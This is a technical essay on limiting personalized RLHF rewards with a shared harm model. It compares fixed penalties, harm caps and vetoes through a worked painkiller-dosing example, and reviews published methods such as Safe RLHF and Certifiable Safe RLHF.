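# Shared harm models as limits on personalized rewards

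## Personal rewards, harm models and ways to combine them

After a language model's initial training, developers use people's judgements of sample replies to make it more helpful and less harmful. They usually combine many people's judgements into one scoring function and train the model to produce replies that score well. Some researchers now want to replace this single function with one for each user. Gârbacea (2026) argues in the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that the single function serves an "average user" who represents no real person particularly well. Gârbacea also accepts that personalization brings risks such as psychological manipulation, and proposes limiting it with safety constraints that apply to everyone.

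One way to build such a bound is with a harm model, a second scoring function, shared by all users, that rates how harmful a reply is. The developer then has two scores for every reply, one for this user's preferences and one for harm, and must decide how the two together determine the language model's output.

Suppose a user with back pain asks a language model whether he can double the dose of his painkiller. In earlier conversations, he always chose the blunt reply over the one with warnings. The model could give one of three replies. The careful reply tells him to keep to the dose on the packet and to see a pharmacist if the pain continues. The curt reply says no and tells him to keep to the dose on the packet. The reckless reply tells him to double it. A reward learned from his past choices could well be highest for the reckless reply, because it contains no warnings and gives him the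 answer he hoped for.

His taste is plausible. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used a reward that predicts user satisfaction, and a regression to find which features of a reply affected it. Cautious phrases and plain refusals lowered the reward in every environment. Telling the user to consult a professional also lowered it in the two environments where the model gave advice. Harmless features, such as asking the user a question, could raise the reward too, so a reward of this kind allows harmful replies but does not require them.

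### Learning a reward from comparisons

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), starts from a reference model, π_ref, already trained on example replies to answer requests. Annotators read a prompt x with two responses and choose the one they prefer. A reward model r(x,y) learns from these choices to score each response y, and the language model is then trained to produce responses with higher scores.

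The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise comparison from 1952, links the choices to the numbers. It gives the probability that an annotator prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one option's reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to 95%. Training finds the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

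The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 100 and 50 explain a choice exactly as well as rewards of 50 and 0, as Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. The size of the difference is also poorly determined when a user is consistent. If the man with back pain picks the blunt reply every time, a gap of 5 fits his choices better than a gap of 3, and a gap of 50 fits them better still. In their experiments, Poddar and colleagues found that the rewards learned for different users had vastly different scales. This is harmless when a reward only ranks replies for one person, but if a developer subtracts a harm score from the reward, one point of harm weighs more against some users' preferences than against others'. Poddar and colleagues address this by replacing the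 raw reward with the probability that a response is preferred to the alternatives in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1.

A language model that trained on the reward alone could drift into whatever odd text happens to score highest. Developers therefore charge it for departing from the reference model, and maximize

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E is the average over prompts and over the responses that the trained model π produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of departing. The problem has an exact solution, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, take from earlier work by Rafailov and colleagues:

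π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the maximum, write the objective as the average under π of r − β·log(π/π_ref) and pull the reward inside the logarithm. What comes out is −β times the divergence between π and the formula above, plus β·log Z(x), which π cannot change. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide.

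So the probability of a response grows exponentially with its reward. In an example with invented numbers, the reference model gives the careful reply 70% of the time, the curt reply 25% and the reckless reply 5%, and the user's rewards for them are 0, 1 and 3. With β = 1, the probability of the reckless reply rises from 5% to 42%. With β = 0.5, it rises to 89%. Real training only approximates the formula, but a reply that the reference model hardly ever gives can become the usual one, as long as its starting probability is above zero.

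### Making the reward personal

A reward model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons does not account for who made them. Li and colleagues prove that, on the pairs in its training data, such a model predicts that each user will prefer a reply with a probability equal to the share of annotators who preferred it. If 70% of annotators preferred the reply with warnings, the model gives every user a 70% chance of preferring it, even a user who never does.

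Training a separate reward model, r_u, on each user's comparisons alone takes more comparisons than most people will ever supply, so researchers usually let users share most of the model. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a common representation that turns each response into a short list of features, and learn only a vector of weights on those features for each user. When there is too little data even for that, they group similar users and fit one model per group. In *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) share parameters inside the network. Each user gets an adapter, a low-rank change to the original model's weights, which is the product of one matrix common to all users and one specific to that user.

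Another approach uses a single model and gives it information about the user. Li and colleagues learn an embedding for each user, a vector that the model reads together with the prompt. They train the language model directly, so the reward is implicit in how far its probabilities move from the reference model's. In one version, the embedding is the sum of a generic vector shared by all users and a personal offset; new users get only the generic vector. Li and colleagues suggest that the generic vector can capture what users have in common on topics like factuality and safety. But the offset is learned from each user's own comparisons, and nothing in the sum prevents it from cancelling the generic vector. A user who always rejects warnings can therefore end up with an embedding that makes the model less likely to give them.

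Variational preference learning, the method of Poddar and colleagues, is designed for new users. An encoder network takes a few of the user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden variable z, which represents whatever about the user shapes their choices. The reward model then scores responses given z. The system is trained to predict the user's choices from z while keeping the distribution over z close to a fixed prior. Poddar and colleagues compare collecting these comparisons in a deployed system to having each user answer 2 to 8 questions from a known survey. In a test with two kinds of simulated user, one favoring helpfulness and the other honesty, the method predicted 75% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for a pooled reward model. With four kinds of simulated user, the figures were 61% and 53%.

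Real people's preferences have proved harder to predict. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, tested several methods on PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which participants marked the replies they preferred. They had data from 1,287 users, with about six dialogues each. A single model for all users predicted 64.4% of choices, and variational preference learning predicted 64.3%. Their own method, which learns starting weights that can be adapted to a new user in about one step, reached 65.3%. Using a larger model does not always help either. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of how well reward models predict individual preferences, a general-purpose model with 20 billion parameters scored below the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family in all three categories.

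A personal reward is a rough guess at what someone likes, made from little evidence, and RLHF then optimizes the language model against that guess.

### What fitting to users does to safety scores

Some measurements support the worry that personalizing reward models makes them less safe. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight personalization methods on three datasets. They also took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it on users' preferences, and tested it on RewardBench, a public benchmark in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher. They report declines of up to 20% on the safety and reasoning parts, which they call a "personalization tax".

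The three datasets differ a good deal. P-SOUPS is synthetic, with artificial users who hold opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, and who disagree about practically every pair. Personal-LLM is synthetic as well: eight existing reward models play the part of eight users. Only Reddit TL;DR has human annotators, five of them, who compared summaries of Reddit posts. They mostly agreed, and a majority vote matches each of them on 81% to 87% of comparisons. The safety accuracies that Dong and colleagues give are these:

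| Reward model | Personal-LLM | Reddit TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| One pooled model for all users | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| One model per user | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| One model that reads a user ID | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

The personal models lost nothing where the users largely agreed, but every model lost something on the synthetic data. The phrase "personalization tax" fits these results awkwardly, because the pooled model, which is not personalized, did worse than the separate models on all three datasets. On P-SOUPS it dropped 22 points and they dropped 10. The damage seems to come from fine-tuning on preferences in general, and to get worse when one model has to learn preferences that contradict each other. The safety figures cover only these three kinds of fine-tuned model, so they don't show how variational preference learning and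 the other methods would do.

Learning the P-SOUPS preferences, which are about expertise, informativeness and style, made reward models worse at telling safe replies from unsafe ones. A developer therefore cannot count on a reward model to keep its safety knowledge after it learns a user's preferences.

RewardBench tests reward models, not generated text, so it doesn't show how much of this would reach the user. A reward model that misranks more pairs will push a language model in worse directions, but how far the text moves depends on β and on the reference model. Some evidence about generated text comes from a different form of personalization, in which a dialogue agent keeps a memory of its user. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that attacks on such agents succeeded more often than attacks on a version without memory, in most categories of harm and even when the memories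 were innocuous. Safety fell more in agents that stored detailed episodes than in agents that stored abstract summaries. These results are consistent with the worry, but they concern memory rather than rewards, so they cannot fill the gap in Dong and colleagues' evidence.

### A harm model that users cannot retrain

If training on personal preferences erodes the safety knowledge in a reward model, a developer can keep that knowledge in a separate model that isn't trained on individual users' comparisons.

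Such a harm model, c(x,y), learns from data much like a reward model's, but with added safety labels. For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had more than 70 crowdworkers label question-answer pairs as safe or unsafe. A pair counted as safe only if it carried no risk in any of 14 categories, including violence, privacy violation and self-harm. The workers then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separate rankings matter because the two can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making methamphetamine count as very helpful in this scheme but are extremely harmful.

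The harmlessness rankings teach the model which of two replies is worse, and the safe and unsafe labels give it a zero point. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), for example, trains its version to score harmful replies above zero and harmless ones below. This may not work for the man with back pain. None of the 14 categories is specifically for bad medical advice, so an annotator would have to put the reckless reply in a related category, such as misinformation about safety, or label it safe.

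Even when rewards are personalized, harm labels are pooled across people, partly because individual users may provide too little data. A user who supplies six conversations about cooking and travel has revealed nothing about what he finds dangerous. Li and colleagues argue against assuming that users are alike, but allow that the assumption may be reasonable for topics such as factuality and safety. A harm model fitted to the user would also defeat its purpose. It would learn from the man with back pain that warnings are worthless, and would then add no limits beyond those already in his reward.

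Pooling also relies on people agreeing more about harm than about quality, and the evidence for this from Ji and colleagues is mixed. Their crowdworkers agreed 82% of the time on whether a reply was safe or unsafe. When they ranked replies by harmlessness, they agreed only 61% of the time, which is little better than guesswork and about the same as the 62% for helpfulness rankings. Even the 82% may overstate agreement among the general public, since all the workers had a college-level education and a quality-control team kept their labels in line with the researchers' definitions.

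### Three rules for combining the scores

A fixed penalty subtracts the harm score from the personal reward, with a weight λ that the developer chooses in advance:

maximize E[r_u(x,y) − λ·c(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

A harm cap leaves the reward as it is and restricts the average harm score to at most τ:

maximize E[r_u(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c(x,y)] ≤ τ.

Training can enforce the cap by raising a weight on harm while average harm is above τ and lowering it while average harm is below τ. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier, also written λ. For a single user, the trained model has the same form as under a fixed penalty, but the developer doesn't have to guess λ because training finds it.

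A veto looks at each response separately:

maximize E[r_u(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), using only responses with c(x,y) ≤ 0.

The dividing line at zero follows *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), which defines a response as safe if and only if its harm score is zero or less.

Now give the careful and the curt reply a harm score of −1 each and the reckless reply +2, and keep β = 1. The solution formula then yields these probabilities:

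| Rule | Careful | Curt | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, no reward | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Personal reward, no limit | 29% | 29% | 42% |
| Fixed penalty, λ = 1 | 49% | 48% | 3% |
| Harm cap, τ = 0 | 34% | 33% | 33% |
| Veto | 51% | 49% | 0% |

The cap leaves the reckless reply at one in three because two replies at −1 balance one at +2, for an average of exactly zero. A multiplier of about 0.13 is enough to reach that average. Lowering τ to −0.9 cuts the reckless reply to 3%, the same as under the penalty, while lowering the penalty's weight to 0.1 raises it to 35%. The example therefore doesn't count against caps in general, because the results depend heavily on settings that a developer has to choose before knowing how large the rewards will be.

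The careful and curt replies are about equally likely under every rule that uses the personal reward, although the careful one is much more likely under the reference model. The harm model gives them similar scores, so the user keeps the bluntness he likes, and the limit affects only the reply that could hurt him. A shared limit on personal rewards is attractive because it can restrict harmful replies while leaving harmless preferences alone.

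All three rules depend on the accuracy of the harm scores. The penalty and the cap use the size of the score, but Ji and colleagues' annotators could barely agree on which of two replies was worse. The veto uses only the sign, which shows whether a reply counts as harmful, and the annotators agreed on that much more. But if the harm model scores the reckless reply slightly below zero instead of at +2, the veto does nothing and the reply is back at 42%.

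## The case for subtracting a fixed harm penalty

Subtracting a fixed penalty, λ·c(x,y), from the personal reward combines the two scores into one, so any method that trains a language model on a single reward can use the result. Because λ is fixed, no second process has to adjust it during training, and the objective stays the same throughout. If the finished model gives a bad reply, the developer can work out exactly how much the personal reward and the penalty each contributed to the reply's score.

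The weight λ is the amount of extra personal reward a reply needs to stay as likely when its harm score rises by one point. In the painkiller example, the probability of the reckless reply falls from 42% without a penalty to 14% at λ = 0.5 and 3% at λ = 1, and a developer can adjust λ to choose how far it falls. A veto has a cutoff instead, so the reckless reply escapes it entirely if the harm model wrongly scores it at −0.1. A penalty with λ = 1 would still lower that reply's probability to 23%, because the other two replies have lower harm scores of −1.

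The same property can make a user's replies blander without making the user any safer, because the penalty keeps favoring lower harm scores even among replies that are all harmless. The developer also has to find a good value for λ.

### Fitting the weights to a reward model

OpenAI researchers had a method for choosing such weights from data. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a safety policy down into yes-or-no propositions about a reply, such as whether it contains a short apology or judgmental language. A language model estimates how likely each proposition is to be true, and the total reward is

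R(x,y) = r(x,y) + Σ wᵢ·φᵢ(x,y).

Here r is a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φᵢ is a probability computed from the propositions, and each wᵢ is a weight. The rule score can raise the total reward as well as lower it, so it also discourages the model from refusing safe requests.

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four replies to each prompt. For a request that the model should refuse, these might be one ideal refusal, two clumsy refusals and one reply with the forbidden content. They then chose the weights that minimize the average, over pairs of replies, of

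max(0, 1 + R(worse reply) − R(better reply)).

A pair adds nothing to this sum if the better reply scores at least one point higher than the other. With only about 20 features for each type of response, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

The method balanced safety and helpfulness well. In human evaluations, a model trained only for helpfulness avoided disallowed content in 93.6% of replies and refused 1.9% of the requests it should have answered. Adding human safety labels raised the avoidance rate to 100% but also raised the rate of wrong refusals to 15.3%. With the rule score, the rates were 97.3% and 3.0%. Hand-set weights generally led to more refusals of safe requests than fitted weights did, which suggests that the fitting matters.

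With personal rewards, the fit would have to work for thousands of reward models at once. For user u, the better reply a beats the worse reply b by one point only if

Σ wᵢ·(φᵢ(a) − φᵢ(b)) ≥ 1 + r_u(b) − r_u(a).

The left side is the same for everyone, but the right side grows with the user's preference for the worse reply. The helpfulness model that Mu and colleagues started from did not separate ideal refusals from replies with disallowed content, so the rules probably did not have to outweigh a strong opposing preference. The man with back pain has one, and weights fitted to a neutral reward model could easily be too small to outweigh it. Fitting one set of weights to all users' reward models together would not reliably help, because a few users with extreme rewards barely change an average over thousands.

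Fitting the weights separately for each user is practical, since each fit takes only a few minutes, and it would automatically give larger weights to users whose rewards favor harmful replies more strongly. Users would then share the same harm scores but have their own weights. However, a reward inferred from a handful of comparisons changes as the user supplies more, and each change could require another fit. A developer could reduce the number of fits by using a check that Mu and colleagues run before training. They count how often the total reward ranks a flawed reply above the ideal one on held-out examples. The developer could run this check for every user and refit the weights only for those whose reward fails it.

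For GPT-5, OpenAI multiplied the two scores instead of adding them. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward h·s, where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has s = 0, so its reward is zero however helpful it is. If a personal score replaced h, such a reply would still get zero however much the user liked it, and there would be no weight to fit. But a borderline reply could still score higher than a safe one. A reply with s = 0.4 that the user loves (h = 1) gets 0.4, while a perfectly safe reply that the user rates at 0.3 gets only 0.3.

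### A penalty with the same solution as a cap

Another way to avoid fine-tuning the weight is to penalize only the amount by which average harm exceeds the cap. Write F(π) for the personal objective, that is, the average reward minus the KL penalty, and C(π) for average harm. The developer then maximizes

F(π) − λ·max(0, C(π) − τ).

This is a rectified penalty, which is zero below the cap and grows in proportion to the excess above it. It gives exactly the same solution as the harm cap once λ passes a precise threshold.

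Let π* be the best model that meets the cap, and let λ* be its optimal multiplier, the weight to which the constrained method converges. Such a multiplier exists if at least one model falls strictly below the cap.

1. With the weight λ*, an ordinary linear penalty has its maximum at π*. At π*, either average harm is exactly τ or the cap isn't binding and λ* is zero, so the penalty term vanishes in both cases. Hence F(π) − λ*·(C(π) − τ) ≤ F(π*) for every model π.
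2. Since max(0, z) is never less than z and never negative, λ·max(0, z) ≥ λ*·z whenever λ ≥ λ*. The rectified penalty therefore takes at least as much from every model as the linear one does.
3. It follows that F(π) − λ·max(0, C(π) − τ) ≤ F(π*) for every π. Since π* pays no penalty, it reaches this upper limit, and the KL term ensures that no other model does.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) proved a result of this kind in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, for simulated agents with tasks such as gathering apples while avoiding bombs. The proof in *e-COP* (2024), another method for training agents under constraints, also combines the minimum of a Lagrangian with the vanishing penalty term.

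The penalty's sharp corner at the cap is essential. A quadratic penalty is almost flat just above the cap, so it barely penalizes a tiny excess, and the best model always overshoots a little when the cap is binding. As *CSPO* (2026) notes, smooth penalties of this kind typically match the constraint only as the weight goes to infinity.

In the painkiller example, a multiplier of about 0.13 was enough to meet a cap of zero. A rectified penalty with a weight of either 1 or 100 gives the same result as the cap, with the probability of the reckless reply still at one in three. Rectifying the penalty makes the result less sensitive to the choice of weight, but it provides only as much safety as the cap requires.

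### One weight for every user

If the developer applies the rectified penalty to each user's own average harm, the exact-penalty argument holds for every user, provided that λ is at least the largest optimal multiplier of any user. A user with harmless tastes has a multiplier of zero and incurs no penalty at any weight. In theory, then, a developer can set the weight high enough for the most extreme user without affecting anyone else, which is the best argument for sharing one fixed weight across personal rewards. With a linear penalty, that weight would also push everyone else's replies toward the lowest harm scores.

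But nobody knows the largest multiplier in advance. If the man's reward model scored the same tastes on twice the scale, his optimal multiplier would rise from 0.13 to 0.92.

A bound on the rewards gives a bound on the multipliers. Suppose the reference model meets the cap by a margin s, and a user's rewards span a range of at most R. Putting the reference model into the inequality from step 1 gives λ*·s ≤ F(π*) − F(π_ref). The right side cannot exceed R, so λ* ≤ R/s. In the example, the reference model's average harm is −0.85, so s = 0.85 and the bound is 3/0.85, or about 3.5. That is far more than the 0.13 needed, but the developer can compute it without knowing the user's tastes. Suppose every personal reward lies between 0 and 1, as in the rescaling by Poddar and colleagues, and the reference model meets the cap by at least s on each user's prompts. Then a weight of 1/s is enough for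 all users, including future ones.

In real training, though, an oversized weight can cause problems. The algorithm must estimate average harm from samples, so a chance run of harmful replies can switch the penalty on when the true average is below the cap. A large weight then turns a small error into a large correction. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error of their approximation grows in proportion to the weight, and *CSPO* warns that large weights can make gradients noisier and behavior overly conservative. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) identifies a further problem, bias, which arises from having to estimate both the constraint and its gradient. Still, Zhang and colleagues found that one fixed weight worked well across their tasks once they had put the training signals on a common scale. Personal rewards would probably need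 the same scaling.

### Certifiable Safe RLHF

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) brought the rectified penalty to language models in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. Their method keeps the penalty's weight fixed throughout training. They argue that adaptive multipliers, as in Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF, make training unstable and enforce the cap only on average over training iterations.

They also replaced the harm model, arguing that the rankings in Safe RLHF's training data can outweigh the safety labels. If annotators keep ranking one safe reply as worse than another, its harm score can rise above zero. Their worked example needs only five replies, but it exaggerates the effect by treating all ten pairs among them as comparisons of the same two replies. Their test is more convincing. They trained a classifier on only the safety labels from Safe RLHF's training data and tested both models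 on 1,000 examples. The Safe RLHF model flagged 422 of 466 safe replies as unsafe, while the classifier flagged 22. The classifier missed 8 of 534 unsafe replies, and the Safe RLHF model missed none.

For the policy experiments, they trained the classifier on 2,500 labeled pairs, many of them about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. It outputs a probability of harm between 0 and 1. They then trained four language models, one for each combination of harm model and training rule, and had people judge the replies to 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test set:

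| Harm model | Training rule | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed rectified penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New classifier | Adaptive multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New classifier | Fixed rectified penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty helped with either harm model, and more with the better one. WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, ranked the four models in the same order. In direct comparisons on 1,172 prompts, counting a tie as half a win, people favored the full method over Safe RLHF 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. All of these models used one general helpfulness reward, so the results don't show how well the penalty works with personalized rewards.

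The "certifiable" in the title refers to a theorem. If every reward lies between −R and R and the weight is at least R/ε, then the model that maximizes the penalized objective exceeds the cap by at most ε and gets at least as much reward as the best model under the cap. A larger excess would incur a penalty above R and make the total negative, so the best capped model would score higher. This assumes that the capped model's average reward isn't negative, which the theorem doesn't state. Doubling the weight to 2R/ε makes this assumption unnecessary. The proof also leaves out the KL penalty and assumes that training finds the true maximum.

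Even with these points fixed, the certificate is loose at a weight of 20, the value Pandit and colleagues list for training. If rewards can reach 10, average harm could exceed its cap by 10/20 = 0.5. With a cap of 0.5, it could reach 1, the worst possible score. Personal rewards make this harder because the certificate means little without a reward limit that holds for every user, and a reward learned from a consistent user's choices has no natural upper limit.

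The certificate also covers only the average of the classifier's harm scores. During training, the penalty switches on when the average over a batch of replies exceeds the cap. The listed thresholds are −0.4 and −0.5, which presumably stand for caps of 0.4 and 0.5 with the sign reversed, since a probability cannot be negative. If a batch has one reply scored as certainly harmful and three scored as certainly harmless, the average is 0.25, which is below both caps, so the penalty stays off.

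Pandit and colleagues offer a stricter guarantee that applies when replies are generated. The system draws several candidate replies and picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for any harm score above the limit. If at least one candidate is within the limit and has a nonnegative reward, a penalty weight of R/ε ensures that the chosen reply exceeds the limit by at most ε. In a test with 80 prompts and ten candidates per prompt, an expert judged 76 of the chosen replies safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF.

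Their test of different weights complicates the case for fixed penalties. When they let the weight vary between 3 and 10, many replies to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. At a fixed weight of 30, every reply fell within the safe region, but many, including safe borderline ones, became much less helpful. By the exact-penalty argument, raising the weight above the optimal multiplier should not reduce helpfulness further, so the loss suggests that sampling noise and approximation matter in practice. It is also unclear how much of the fixed penalty's advantage in the table comes from keeping the weight constant and how much from making it larger.

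## The case for capping average harm

With a harm cap, the developer doesn't have to choose a weight on harm, which is especially useful when personal rewards vary widely in scale. Doubling the scale of the painkiller user's rewards raised the multiplier he needed about sevenfold. The algorithm makes that adjustment while the cap stays at zero, whereas a developer using a fixed weight would have to notice the change and correct for it.

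### A harm score with a meaningful zero

A cap of zero makes sense only if a harm score of zero has a definite meaning, and rankings alone don't give it one. Adding 5 to every harm score leaves the Bradley–Terry probability of every ranking unchanged, but it moves many replies from below zero to above it.

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues fix the zero point with the safe and unsafe labels. If annotators ranked reply y₁ as more harmful than reply y₂, the pair adds this amount to the training loss:

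−log σ(c(x,y₁) − c(x,y₂)) − log σ(s₁·c(x,y₁)) − log σ(s₂·c(x,y₂)).

Here s is +1 for a reply labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe. The first term is the usual loss for a comparison. The other two push the scores of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparisons with an imaginary borderline reply that scores zero, so σ(c) is the probability that a reply is worse than borderline. On this reading, the reckless reply's score of +2 means an 88% chance of an unsafe label, and the careful reply's −1 means a 27% chance.

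The separate labels also made annotators agree more often, on 69% of helpfulness judgments and 67% of safety judgments, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. The resulting harm models classified 96% of replies correctly in the first round of training and about 85% in the next two, but they ranked only 74% to 76% of test pairs correctly across the three rounds.

Whether the rankings help is less clear. Pandit and colleagues got safer language models by replacing this harm model with a classifier trained only on labels. Dai and colleagues had also tried using a classifier's scores, but found that they improved harmlessness much less than the full harm model did. Pandit and colleagues trained their classifier on many jailbreaks and also tested their language models on jailbreaks, which may explain part of the difference.

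### Adjusting the multiplier during training

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every reply to have a harm score of zero or less. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they capped the average instead, which lets harmless replies make up for harmful ones. To enforce the cap, they use the Lagrangian, which combines the objective and the constraint in one expression:

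L(π, λ) = E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ·(E[c(x,y)] − τ).

Training changes the language model π to make L larger and moves λ to make L smaller, so λ rises while average harm is above τ and falls while it is below. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The language model replies to a batch of prompts, and the reward and harm models score the replies.
2. An update to the language model increases (reward − λ·harm)/(1 + λ). The division keeps the updates from growing with λ.
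3. The algorithm updates a running average of the harm scores and then adjusts the multiplier by the rule ln λ ← ln λ + α·λ·(average harm − τ).

Working with the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive, and the learning rate α sets how quickly λ changes. At α = 0.04 and λ = 1, an average harm two points above the cap raises λ to about 1.08.

The implementation differs from the formula only in how it applies the KL penalty, subtracting half from the reward and adding half to the harm score. After the division by 1 + λ, the KL term therefore has a constant weight of β/2. Multiplying through by 1 + λ shows that the language model maximizes r − λ·c with a KL weight of (1 + λ)·β/2, so a higher multiplier λ also pulls it closer to the reference model.

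Dai and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small model. They ran three rounds, each with new annotations, a new reward model and a new harm model. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The cap was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. By the end, the share of replies to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers marked as harmful had fallen from 53.1% to 2.5%.

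The model also became more helpful. In human comparisons, its Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses as in chess, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer the final model to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

These gains come from the whole procedure, including the new data, so they don't show how much the adaptive multiplier contributed. A comparison with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 is more informative. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF when GPT-4 judged the replies.

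In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final multiplier leads to the same model, so the adaptive method has no advantage once training has converged. If it did better in the experiments, either the best fixed weight lay between the values tested or changing the weight during training helped. Pandit and colleagues found the opposite with their rectified penalty, where a fixed weight did better. The experiments therefore don't establish that adaptive multipliers train better models. Their clearer advantage is that the developer doesn't need seven training runs to find a weight, which matters more when every user has a different reward.

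### Solving for the multiplier

A developer can also calculate the multiplier before changing the language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the full derivation.

For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian is the ordinary RLHF objective with r − λc in place of r, plus the constant λτ. The solution formula for RLHF therefore gives the best model immediately:

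π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) − λ·c(x,y))/β) / Z_λ(x).

Here Z_λ(x) is the average of the exponential term over the reference model's replies. The derivation of that formula also shows that the maximum for each prompt is β·log Z_λ(x). The largest possible value of the Lagrangian is therefore

g(λ) = E[β·log Z_λ(x)] + λτ,

with the average taken over prompts. This is the dual function, and it depends on a single number, λ, instead of on a whole language model.

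For every λ, no model that meets the cap can score higher than g(λ) on the original objective. Such a model's average harm is at most τ, so the last term of the Lagrangian is zero or positive, and the Lagrangian is at least as large as the objective. The lowest value of g gives the tightest upper limit on the model's score.

To find the lowest point, take the slope. Differentiating log Z_λ(x) brings down a factor of −c/β and leaves an average of c weighted by exactly the probabilities of π_λ. Hence

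g′(λ) = τ − (average harm under π_λ).

If the lowest point is at some λ above zero, the slope there is zero and average harm equals τ. The model π_λ then meets the cap and reaches the upper limit, so it is the best model under the cap. If average harm is at or below τ when λ = 0, no penalty is needed.

Differentiating again gives g″(λ) = Var(c)/β, where Var(c) is the variance of the harm scores under π_λ, averaged over prompts. A variance is never negative, so average harm never rises as λ rises. Binary search can therefore find λ by repeatedly halving the range that contains it.

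In the painkiller example with a cap of zero, suppose the search for the multiplier λ starts between 0 and 2. At the midpoint, λ = 1, average harm is −0.90, so λ is larger than necessary and the search continues between 0 and 1. Average harm is −0.58 at λ = 0.5 and −0.23 at λ = 0.25. At λ = 0.125 it is 0.0004, so four steps get very close to the answer.

The main condition, known as Slater's condition, is that at least one model has average harm strictly below the cap. The example shows why the inequality must be strict. The lowest possible average harm there is −1, for a model that never gives the reckless reply. That model meets a cap of exactly −1, but no finite multiplier produces it, because the exponential formula never reduces a probability to zero. No model meets a cap of −1.1.

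Chittepu and colleagues also assume that rewards and harm scores are bounded and that the model gives only replies the reference model could give. Their derivation lets the model assign any probabilities to those replies. A real network can produce only the probabilities its parameters allow, so training may miss the cap even with the right multiplier.

### Calibrating a model without retraining it

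Chittepu and colleagues use the dual in a method called LARA, which leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. LARA samples replies from the reference model, estimates g from their rewards and harm scores, and finds the multiplier λ by binary search. When the system answers a user, LARA uses r − λc to choose among replies. The simplest version, best-of-N, returns the highest-scoring of N complete replies.

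For calibration, they used 2,000 prompts with 20 replies each. They resampled this data 10,000 times and took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting multipliers, a deliberately cautious choice. The resampling took about two minutes. With best-of-20 on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, different caps gave these results:

| Harm cap | Multiplier | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
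| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | not achievable |

The system met every achievable cap, but the multiplier rose steeply as the cap approached the lowest average harm the model could reach. Lowering the cap from −4.25 to −4.50 raised the multiplier tenfold. A developer who sets a strict cap could therefore unintentionally make the harm score overwhelm the reward.

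A cap of −4 also has no fixed meaning. Chittepu and colleagues describe training their harm model on harmfulness rankings with the standard Bradley–Terry loss, which doesn't determine a zero point. They chose caps of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B because the two models started from different levels of average harm, so each cap limits harm relative to where its model began.

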